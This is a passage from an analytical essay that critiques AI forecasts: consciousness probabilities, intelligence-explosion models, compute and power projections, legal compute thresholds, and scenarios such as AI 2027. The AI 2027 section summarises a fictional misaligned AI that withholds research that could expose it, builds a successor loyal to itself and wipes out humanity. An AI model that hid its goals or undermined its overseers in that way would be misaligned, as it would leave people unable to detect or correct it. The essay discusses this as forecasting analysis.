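To combine the stances, Shiller and colleagues asked 13 specialists to rate the plausibility of each from 0 to 10, and weighted the stances by their average scores. Resemblance to human information processing had the highest average, 5.9, and received about 11% of the total weight. The theory that consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields in the brain averaged 1.7 and received 3%. The specialists disagreed widely, with two rating biological analogy 0 and three rating it 9. But the weights hardly affected the final result for language models, which was 0.08 with or without them.

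| System | Probability of consciousness, from a prior of 0.17 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 |

A ratio above 1 means the evidence favours consciousness. ELIZA's probability of 0.006 implies a ratio of 0.03, and the published 0.05 comes from rounding the probability up to 0.01 first. The human figure is below 1 partly because the model leaves out people's own experience, which is the best evidence they have.

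Shiller and colleagues concluded that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. That conclusion averages over stances that gave very different results. Language models scored 0.57 on the stance about complex cognition, and the evidence also raised their probability of being conscious on three others. They did worst on the stances about biology and electromagnetic fields. Chickens scored higher than language models on every stance except complex cognition and resemblance to a person. Whether a chatbot is conscious therefore depends mostly on whether biology matters, and the researchers' model can't settle that.

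A later paper, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), offers an explanation for the split. It arranges theories of consciousness in a hierarchy of levels, only some of which depend on what a system is made of. Under this hierarchy, language models should do well on the cognitive stances and badly on the biological ones, as they did. The paper recommends that researchers spread their credence over several levels.

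The January report assessed models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus but no reasoning models, so the 0.08 figure was already out of date when it appeared. Shiller and colleagues are preparing a new version, and *The Economist* used some of its updated data in an August 2026 article.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A figure like 0.08 depends on dozens of judgements that could reasonably have gone another way, even though it looks like a measurement. Critics had already made this complaint about the animal estimates. The forum post *Reasons to be skeptical of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights* objected that the project's creators had used their own subjective beliefs to choose the models, the evidence and the weights. In an exchange under *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, a defender pointed out that even a 20% credence in animals having no welfare range wouldn't cut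 the estimates tenfold. The critic agreed, since the cut would be only a fifth, but thought the weights were already close to arbitrary. Rethink Priorities called the estimates placeholders, for use in decisions that couldn't wait for better research.

The consciousness report contains some of the best evidence for the objection. In one test, Shiller and colleagues merged the nine grades of support and demandingness into five. Under global workspace theory, that change alone lowered the probability of consciousness from about 0.80 to 0.4 for humans and from 0.57 to 0.3 for chickens. The model also treats related indicators as separate evidence, so it may count the same ability twice.

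Shiller and colleagues accept much of this. They write that it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the figure depends heavily on the prior. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it spreads the results out enough to see the differences. They published the probabilities to show how the model works, but they tentatively endorse the comparisons. The four systems came out in the same order with every prior they tried, and the evidence almost always moved each probability in the same direction. They also argue that people will have to judge AI consciousness somehow, and that a model with all its choices written down at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

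The comparisons are more reliable than the probabilities but less informative. The team used the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA to check that the model was sensible, so the only new information in the ranking is that language models fall between ELIZA and chickens, which few people would have doubted. Readers also can't simply apply the ratio of 0.43 to their own prior. The last step averages 13 probabilities, which isn't a Bayesian update, so the overall ratio changes with the prior. For humans, it is 28 when the prior is 1/6 but about 19 when the prior is 1/2.

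Shiller and colleagues hoped that estimates like these would help people decide when to take precautions, but to do that a company or regulator needs to know roughly how high the probability is, not just a ranking. As long as nobody quotes the 8% figure, the model still seems worth having as a first attempt at this question, because it can be used to find out which disagreements matter.

### Forethought and the software intelligence explosion

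Forethought, a research nonprofit that works on the transition to very advanced AI, has the most direct link to Open Philanthropy's reports, because Tom Davidson moved there. In 2025 he and several co-authors studied what might happen once AI can do all AI research work. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. Two, better chip designs and more chip factories, require new hardware. The third needs only better software, so it could start first and move fastest.

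Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined whether the software loop would speed up or die out. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they then improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and a single parameter captures this:

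r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is all the research ever done on the problem, including the early work by humans. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research done each month.

If r is 0.7, doubling software efficiency takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies the total by 2.7. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2.7 times as much work as the last. The AI researchers are only twice as productive, so each doubling takes 2.7/2, or about 1.35, times as long as the one before, and progress slows.

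If r is 1.4, each doubling needs 1.64 times as much work as the one before. Researchers who are twice as productive finish it in 82% of the time, so each doubling is faster than the last. If r is exactly 1, the work needed doubles along with productivity, and every doubling takes equally long.

The table starts each case with a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
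|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 1 month | 2 years 5 months |

If r stayed at 1.4, each doubling would take so much less time than the last that an infinite number would fit into less than three years. Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall and the process must stop.

Researchers estimate r by comparing past gains in efficiency with the amount of research behind them. Eth and Davidson thought this evidence suggested that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below it. This uncertainty is a serious problem because, in the table, raising r from 0.7 to 1.4 shortens 27 years to less than three.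 The article also warns that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. It proposes running experiments instead of arguing over old data.

### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in the scenario they get no new chips. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might have most of them waiting for the same machines. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however clever its designers are.

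Eth and Davidson took both problems seriously but thought they could be overcome. Their main argument was that better algorithms had in the past also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could keep getting faster as the software improved.

This works well if researchers can learn what they need from small models, or from models of a fixed ability, but less well if they have to test an idea at close to the largest scale available. In that case, better algorithms make the largest model more capable, but the laboratory can't run more of these tests than before. The historical estimates of r don't resolve this, because training compute was growing more than fourfold a year during much of the period they cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

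### How big would the explosion be?

A loop that speeds up could still reach the limits of software early. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a simulation to estimate how far the loop would go. Besides r, the simulation's main inputs are how much AI speeds up software progress at the start, how far software is from its limits, and how much less each extra researcher adds when many work at once. The paper includes pseudocode (the program's steps in near-English), a section on each input and a list of limitations.

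Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of the explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten. They measure a year of progress as the combined gain from hardware and software at recent rates, but the explosion has to produce all of that gain through software. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Alexander took from Epoch AI's figures, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by about 1,200, or slightly more than ten doublings.

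Even with r at 1.4, those ten doublings take more than two years in the table. To fit them into one year, the first would have to take about two and a half months instead of six. Software efficiency has recently tripled each year, or doubled every seven or eight months, so AI would have to make research about three times faster from the outset. With r at 0.7, the initial speedup would have to be more than thirtyfold. A large enough initial boost could produce a burst of progress even if the loop then faded.

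Davidson and Houlden used Greenblatt's estimate to illustrate what a million-fold gain in efficiency might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, could end up with 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. They called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and said they didn't put much faith in the specific numbers. Still, the 60% and 20% are their own credences, unlike the probability Rethink Priorities published, which its researchers declined to adopt as their own.

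The weakest input is probably the distance to the limits of software. Davidson estimated it by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the results. After one reviewer pointed out that more fundamental improvements might be possible, Davidson raised the limit. In a comment under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he agreed it was fair to call the simulation's range for this input much too narrow. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.

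## Think-tank projections and compute thresholds in law

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive so that it could decide how to divide its grants. Government officials make different decisions, such as which developers must report to a regulator or whether to speed up permits for power lines. The policy think tanks that write for them therefore estimate what a rule will cover and what infrastructure will be needed. This is easier in one way, because a think tank can leave out the part of Cotra's model that nobody could measure, which is the compute a transformative system would need. It can just extrapolate the trends in compute, cost and electricity.

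### Two growth rates, two kinds of advice

An early example came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long the training compute of the largest models could keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported in 2018. They based the cost of computation on what Google charged to rent its AI chips. If the trend held, training the largest model would cost about $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and as much as US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computation halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

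*AI and Compute* also projected that, by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most, and might have broken already. They advised the government to focus on attracting and training researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power.

The CSET brief was right that the trend couldn't last. Epoch AI found that compute was doubling more slowly, about every six months. The CSET trend predicted a model using about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021, but nothing near that size appeared until Google announced Gemini Ultra two years later. Slower growth also costs less, so developers kept scaling up for longer than the brief suggested.

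The brief has an explicit model, with the calculations on GitHub, and its charts show ranges for computing prices and economic growth. It includes no appendices or outside reviews, and it gives no probability for its conclusion.

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) used the slower growth rate. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, started from GPT-4's training run, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million. He took nearly all his growth rates from Epoch AI's researchers. Training compute for the largest models was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. At those rates, the cost of the largest training run would rise about 2.4-fold a year (3.3 divided by 1.4), to $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion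 in 2030.

Scharre thought a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, enough for runs using about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s. In a second projection, he assumed that growth in spending would slow as spending rose, with the doubling time lengthening by 1.5 months each year, a figure he called arbitrary. Under that assumption, the largest run would cost only $10 billion in 2033.

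Scharre's advice was close to the opposite of CSET's. He expected compute to become more important over the next 10 to 15 years, and thought governments could regulate AI through it. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast compute will grow. If it doubles every 3.4 months, further growth becomes unaffordable almost at once, and a policy built on compute would soon be useless. If it doubles every seven months, the trend can continue for most of the decade. As Scharre noted, his projections, like Cotra's, are far more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting point.

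Of the think-tank studies here, Scharre's is the closest in form to Open Philanthropy's reports, and Open Philanthropy funded it. The study gives a 95% confidence interval for each growth rate and has four appendices, one of them on uncertainty in the cost projections. Scharre thanked five people for commenting on drafts, including Sevilla and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, but didn't publish their comments. He gave no credences of his own, and described the figures as what would happen if the trends continued, not as predictions.

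### How much electricity?

By 2025 think tanks were asking more about AI's electricity needs than about its cost. Heim had joined RAND by then, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. With his colleagues Konstantin Pilz and Yusuf Mahmood, he projected that AI data centres worldwide could need 68 gigawatts (GW) by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. All the world's data centres had a capacity of 88 GW in 2022, according to the key findings reprinted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

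RAND calculated the 327 GW by taking Epoch AI's middle estimate of how fast chip production could grow, 70% a year, and applying it to power demand. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, explains this calculation. Because the 70% is an estimate of how many chips factories could make, the projection assumes that customers will buy all of them and find sites with the power to run them.

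If demand grew from RAND's projected 68 GW in 2027 at 30% a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would reach about 150 GW by 2030. At 100% a year, the high end, it would reach about 540 GW. RAND's key findings include only the 327 GW projection for 2030. The projections also depend on the starting point. RAND put demand at 21 GW in 2025, while EPRI applied the same 70% annual growth rate to a base of 10 GW and got 140 GW for 2030. When EPRI used a forecast of cloud companies' investment instead, it got 60 GW.

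RAND's figure of 8 GW for a single training run by 2030 has more support. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis had estimated 6 GW, EPRI gave a range of 4 to 16 GW, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which Pilz also worked on, projected 9 GW.

The 2025 projection has a model that readers can recompute, and RAND says all its research reports go through peer review. But the projection's key findings express uncertainty mainly through the word "could" and the condition that current trends persist. Such qualifications are easy to lose. RAND compared the 68 GW projected for 2027 with California's total power capacity, which was 86 GW. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations agency ITU, instead places the comparison after the 327 GW projected for 2030, which is nearly four times California's capacity.

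RAND accompanied its projection with advice, warning in its newsletter that companies might build abroad if the United States couldn't supply the power, and suggesting simpler permits. In March 2025 the three researchers and two colleagues sent the White House their priorities for expanding energy supply in *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025). RAND does not always send working papers like this one to peer review, so the advice to the White House may have been checked less than the projection. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, similarly argued that because training compute was growing about fivefold a year, the country would probably have to be able to build 5 GW clusters within five years to stay at the frontier.

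RAND's 2026 work deals more directly with construction. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) offers a framework for comparing possible locations. Another report, summarised in *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), examines how much extra power the United States could free up by 2030. The researchers collected 66 barriers from the literature and from experts, kept the 17 that the federal government could address in time, and sorted them into four groups.

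| Barrier | Capacity that reforms could unlock by 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Slow permits | 16–54 |
| Slow and costly connection to the grid | 65–130 |
| Underused transmission lines | 0–7 |
| Limits on backup and on-site generation | 11–106 |
| Total | 92–297 |

The total runs from the sum of the low figures to the sum of the high ones. Adding the figures this way fits badly with RAND's finding that the barriers depend on each other. Faster permits achieve little if the finished power plant then waits years for a grid connection. A government that carried out only some of the reforms might therefore get less from each than the table suggests.

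RAND asks readers to treat the figures as ranges, not precise forecasts. This states the uncertainty more clearly than the single numbers of 2025 did, and the work behind the summary is peer-reviewed. The model is less open, though. A reader of the summary can redo the addition but can't work out where the 65 GW came from. For comparison, RAND estimated that about 300 GW of planned US capacity would yield only 82 GW of dependable supply by 2030, after allowing for unfinished projects, retirements and reliability. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* cautions that AI will have to share those 82 GW with other users.

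### Why regulators chose training compute

Legislators, meanwhile, were using training compute to identify AI models that might be dangerous. A law on such models needs a way to recognise them, preferably before anyone can use them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the best available signal.

Their main reason was that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Developers could escape a rule based on test results by deliberately doing badly, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally makes the model worse. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler put the cost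 of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental. The preamble to the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, also says that developers have to set aside computing resources in advance and so can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold.

Heim and Koessler also called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, but each of these correlations is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or banks can withstand an attack.

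### The lines in European and American law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to society is possible, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

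A lower compute threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines of July 2025 raised it to 10^23.

Outsiders can seldom estimate training compute so exactly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4, for example, ran from 1.1 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A legal threshold is either met or not, so the Act leaves the calculation to the developer, who knows the real figure.

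President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and required less. Developers training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans and security measures, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two state laws signed later that year use the same 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that many operations, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December.

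The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the legal text, and *Recital 111*, which gives the reasons for classifying models this way, cite no source for the European compute threshold. Some websites credit Epoch AI's research with producing it, but Epoch AI, describing its own work, says only that it might estimate how many developers a threshold would affect and point out that the threshold must rise to keep that number small.

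Sevilla and Heim helped write *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the Commission. It discusses how to update thresholds, but it came out more than a year after the Act took effect, so it can't be the source of the original figure. The record supports a smaller role for Epoch AI, whose database Heim and Koessler, among others, used to check which models exceeded the threshold.

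### How quickly a fixed line fills up

A compute threshold that covers one model today will cover many within a few years. Suppose ten developers each release one model a year, each four months behind the one ahead of it, so that the last is three years behind the leader. If everyone's training compute grows fivefold a year, the last developer's models use 1/125 as much as the leader's. The table starts in the year the leader first reaches the threshold.

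| Years after the first crossing | Leader's compute, relative to the line | Developers over the line | Models over the line so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 125 | 10 | 22 |

The threshold would also have to rise fivefold a year to keep covering only the leader, from 10^26 to more than 10^28 in three years. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year instead, it would reach 64 times the original 10^26 threshold in the third year, rather than 125 times.

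Only rough counts are available of models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 crossed it in 2022. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler named four models that had crossed it or probably had, and thought there might be a handful more. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were likely above it. Tech Jacks Solutions reported more than 30 in May 2026 and credited Epoch AI, but it had reported 12 less than two weeks earlier and couldn't explain the increase, so its figure is only a rough guide.

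No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP by July 2024. xAI's Grok 3 probably exceeded that soon afterwards. EPRI thinks xAI may have trained it for around 120 days, and the company's cluster then had about 100,000 H100 chips. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the leaders reached 10^26 in mid-2024 and the rest followed as in the table, one to two dozen models would be above it by late 2026. This extrapolation relies on invented gaps between developers, and the real number could easily be half or double that.

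### What the line misses

As the threshold covers more models, it also becomes easier to build a capable model below it. Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match GPT-4 with about one-fiftieth of its compute, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The new model could then be far below the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

Heim and Koessler saw that this gives regulators reasons to move the threshold both ways. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computation lets more small developers reach it, which is a reason to raise it. The choice depends on which danger the law is meant to address. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the worry is that the newest models will have unprecedented abilities, but if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, it should fall as models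 need less computation to acquire that ability.

Heim and Koessler read the EU Act as setting a standard that moves with the most advanced models, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with them. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology changes, and Regnier agreed that the Commission should do so. Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews.

Reasoning models create a different problem. They work through a question at length before answering, and tend to do better when they use more computation on it. That computation doesn't count as training compute, so two models with the same training compute can have very different abilities. Regnier said the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

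The link with training compute has weakened but still exists. EPRI expected developers of reasoning models to keep increasing training as well, because a better-trained model needs less computation to reach a good answer. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the first, large training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute. By 2025, however, companies were rapidly scaling up the later training that produces reasoning models, according to Anthropic's chief executive. The EU Act and SB 53 both count training after the first run, which now looks like the better rule.

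The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor measure of risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accepted much of the first point, but replied that a threshold only has to be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. In their view, the precautions a model needs should then depend on tests of what it can do. Other laws use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires extra risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, whether or not a particular platform is harmful.

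This is a good defence of reporting rules like those in the 2023 order, since a needless report is a small burden on a developer. It is less convincing for the EU Act, which also requires developers of models above the threshold to reduce risks and improve security. Heim and Koessler admitted that these extra duties might go beyond what a filter should do, and hoped that the Act's codes of practice would tie the strictest measures to test results.

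The defence is weaker for a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, which may never be tested, than for a harmless one above it, which later tests can clear. That is a reason to set the threshold low and accept some unnecessary paperwork. It also helps that the Commission can designate models below 10^25 based on factors such as the number of users and the quality of the training data, but someone has to notice the model first.

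## The scenario narratives of 2025

In 2025 several groups wrote scenario narratives, which are dated, step-by-step stories of one possible future. The groups tried to describe what companies, governments and AI systems might do, whereas Scharre could project that a training run would cost $50 billion in 2030 without describing anything else about that year.

A forecast assigns probabilities to many outcomes, as Cotra did with her dates for transformative AI. A single story doesn't do this, though people often call it a forecast. A planning scenario is one of a contrasting set, written so that officials can check how a policy would do in each. No single scenario has to be likely. A recommendation describes what someone ought to do. One document can mix these, and the best-known scenario narrative and its sequel did so in different ways.

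### AI 2027

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might overtake humans at every kind of mental work within three years. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write it. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts to make them more engaging.

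Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, a 2021 blog post titled *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated American limits on chip exports to China and AI models that reason step by step. Alexander listed its misses in *Introducing AI 2027*. The export limits came more than a year earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

The new story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 its AI systems have made its algorithm research 50% faster. In January 2027 they triple the pace, and in February China steals the latest model. By September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and its algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would with humans alone. But Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend, and it holds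 back on research that might expose this. Staff notice warning signs, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of managers and officials then has to decide whether to slow down, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

From there the story has two endings. If the committee races on, Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. AI systems fill the world with robots and factories in 2028 and 2029, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and gets an AI that shares its developers' goals, though a small group of people may end up with most of the power.

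On the website, a panel beside the text updates as the reader scrolls. In the late 2026 section, for example, it lists OpenBrain's annual revenue as $35 billion and its power needs as 6 GW.

### Where the story came from

Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might develop, and security. Together they look like an Open Philanthropy report with a short story added, but the story and the supplements are only loosely connected.

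Cotra's date came out of her model. Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team had copied the computing figures into the story and used the work on speed to help space out the milestones. But the supplements on dates and speed came late and mostly explained the reasoning behind what the team had already written. The team didn't move the events to 2028 or 2029 because that would have meant a lot of rewriting. Readers can get a new date by changing an input to the timelines model, but they can't use it to recompute the story.

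The team wrote the story by asking what would happen next, period by period, until it reached an ending. Then it threw the draft away and started again, several times. It also learned from about 25 wargames, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website. In each game, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out events from April 2027, when, in the story, an American company has an AI that outperforms any human coder and China has stolen a copy. The games start there because the team thinks nothing later in the story comes close to a robust prediction.

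Most games end with superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every mental task. But the AI is misaligned in some games and not in others, Taiwan is invaded in some, and a few end in world war. This variety suggests that the second half of the published story is one of many possible outcomes. The games can't show whether the first half is likely, because the players start after it.

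More than 100 people commented on drafts. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* lists Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky in its acknowledgements, along with Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI. The project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Lifland told Filan he was disappointed by how few high-quality responses followed, given how many people had read the story.

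### The most likely year and the median

None of the five expected AI to advance quite as fast as it does in the story. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The project defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at almost all mental tasks. The five chose 2027 for the story because it had been Kokotajlo's median when the project began, and they still thought it was roughly the most likely single year.

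The most likely year for AGI can be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and less in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 20%, which fits Alexander's description of the story at its launch as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

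The writing method also leaves out unlikely events and delays. Lifland gave Filan the example of some very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Delays are left out because each step may be likely to happen on schedule even when the whole series is not. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* similarly warned readers not to confuse the mode (the most likely value) with the median, and described the project as a story about how things could plausibly go fast.

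Many readers missed the distinction. When the team published a new timelines model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the new model's output and reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. They also credited him with results that used Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to this coverage but acknowledged that the team hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the team added a note about all this to the top of the story. A year in the title was always likely to overshadow a distribution in a supplement, and Lifland said the name had drawn more attention to dates than the team anticipated.

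### Why write a story at all?

The team's main argument for the scenario form is that writing out concrete events exposes gaps in abstract claims. For example, to write a scene in which governments slow down because AI has become dangerous, a writer must decide who finds the evidence, who else sees it, how far behind China is, and what officials would give up by waiting.

Writing the hopeful ending of AI 2027 exposed a problem that someone assigning a probability to "humanity slows down in time" might never have noticed. Lifland said the team had tried for some time to write a version in which solving alignment takes much longer than two or three months and humanity still comes through. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required more cooperation between the United States and China than they could believe. In the published ending, OpenBrain therefore slows down only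 briefly and is lucky that this is enough.

The team also argued that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, and compared its work to American military exercises about a war over Taiwan. The story format also attracted readers. Very few people outside the field have read Cotra's 200 pages, but almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, according to the project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Lifland said this was around the 90th percentile of the attention he had expected.

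### How detail lowers the probability

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027. If that happens, there might be a 50% chance that China has stolen a leading model, then a 30% chance that someone leaks evidence of misalignment to a newspaper, and a 30% chance that a joint committee makes the decision. These four numbers are invented, but Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI develops in the story. If we use 15% for the goals, the probability of the story falls with each added detail from 20% to 10%, 3%, 0.9% and finally 0.14%, or about one in 740.

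Readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because the details explain each other. The leak gives the government a reason to step in, and the theft gives the committee a reason not to stop. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

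Multiplying the probabilities of stages can also make a risk look too small, as Yudkowsky argued against Carlsmith's 5%. One in 740 is the chance of this particular story, and AI might escape human control in many other ways, so the small product is not a reason to dismiss the warning in *AI 2027*. But readers shouldn't raise their estimate of the danger just because the story is coherent, though that is hard to avoid when a skilled writer has spent months making it so.

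The AI Futures Project acknowledged the trade-off before publication, writing that any forecast this specific "will inevitably be inaccurate". Lifland told Filan that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. That is a reasonable aim for a thinking exercise, but it fits less well with the goal stated in the story's introduction, "predictive accuracy".

A scenario's details can also imply a claim that nobody argues for. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the critic SE Gyges objected that Chinese AI is misaligned in every version of the story, while American AI at least has a chance of being aligned. This makes winning the race look equivalent to staying safe. The AI 2027 team never defended that as a general claim, and a probability table wouldn't have suggested it, but when a story has only two endings, readers can mistake a plot choice for a finding.

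### Five futures for European policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, avoided some of these problems by writing several scenarios. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025) contains five, which include a plateau in AI's abilities, growing corporate power, competition between the United States and China, and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. The scenarios are meant to help policymakers make decisions under uncertainty, and the think tank says they are not predictions.

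It also published its method. The staff began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other. They defined each as a yes-or-no question. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The staff discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into similar futures. A group of outside experts commented along the way.

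One of these judgements removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. The staff ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI could already speed up research threefold. But they defined such a race as both governments launching big projects, for instance with investments of over $10 billion, and governments could easily do that before AI speeds up research that much. The staff also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures unlikely.

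A reader therefore can't treat the five scenarios as equally likely, or as covering everything that might happen. But the published rules let readers find where they disagree and catch errors. For example, the method defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year in one place and at least one year in another. Nobody can check the plot of *AI 2027* this way, because the reasons for dropping each alternative weren't recorded. However, a list of nine yes-or-no answers is much less likely than that plot to make someone notice that the committee would have only two months to decide.

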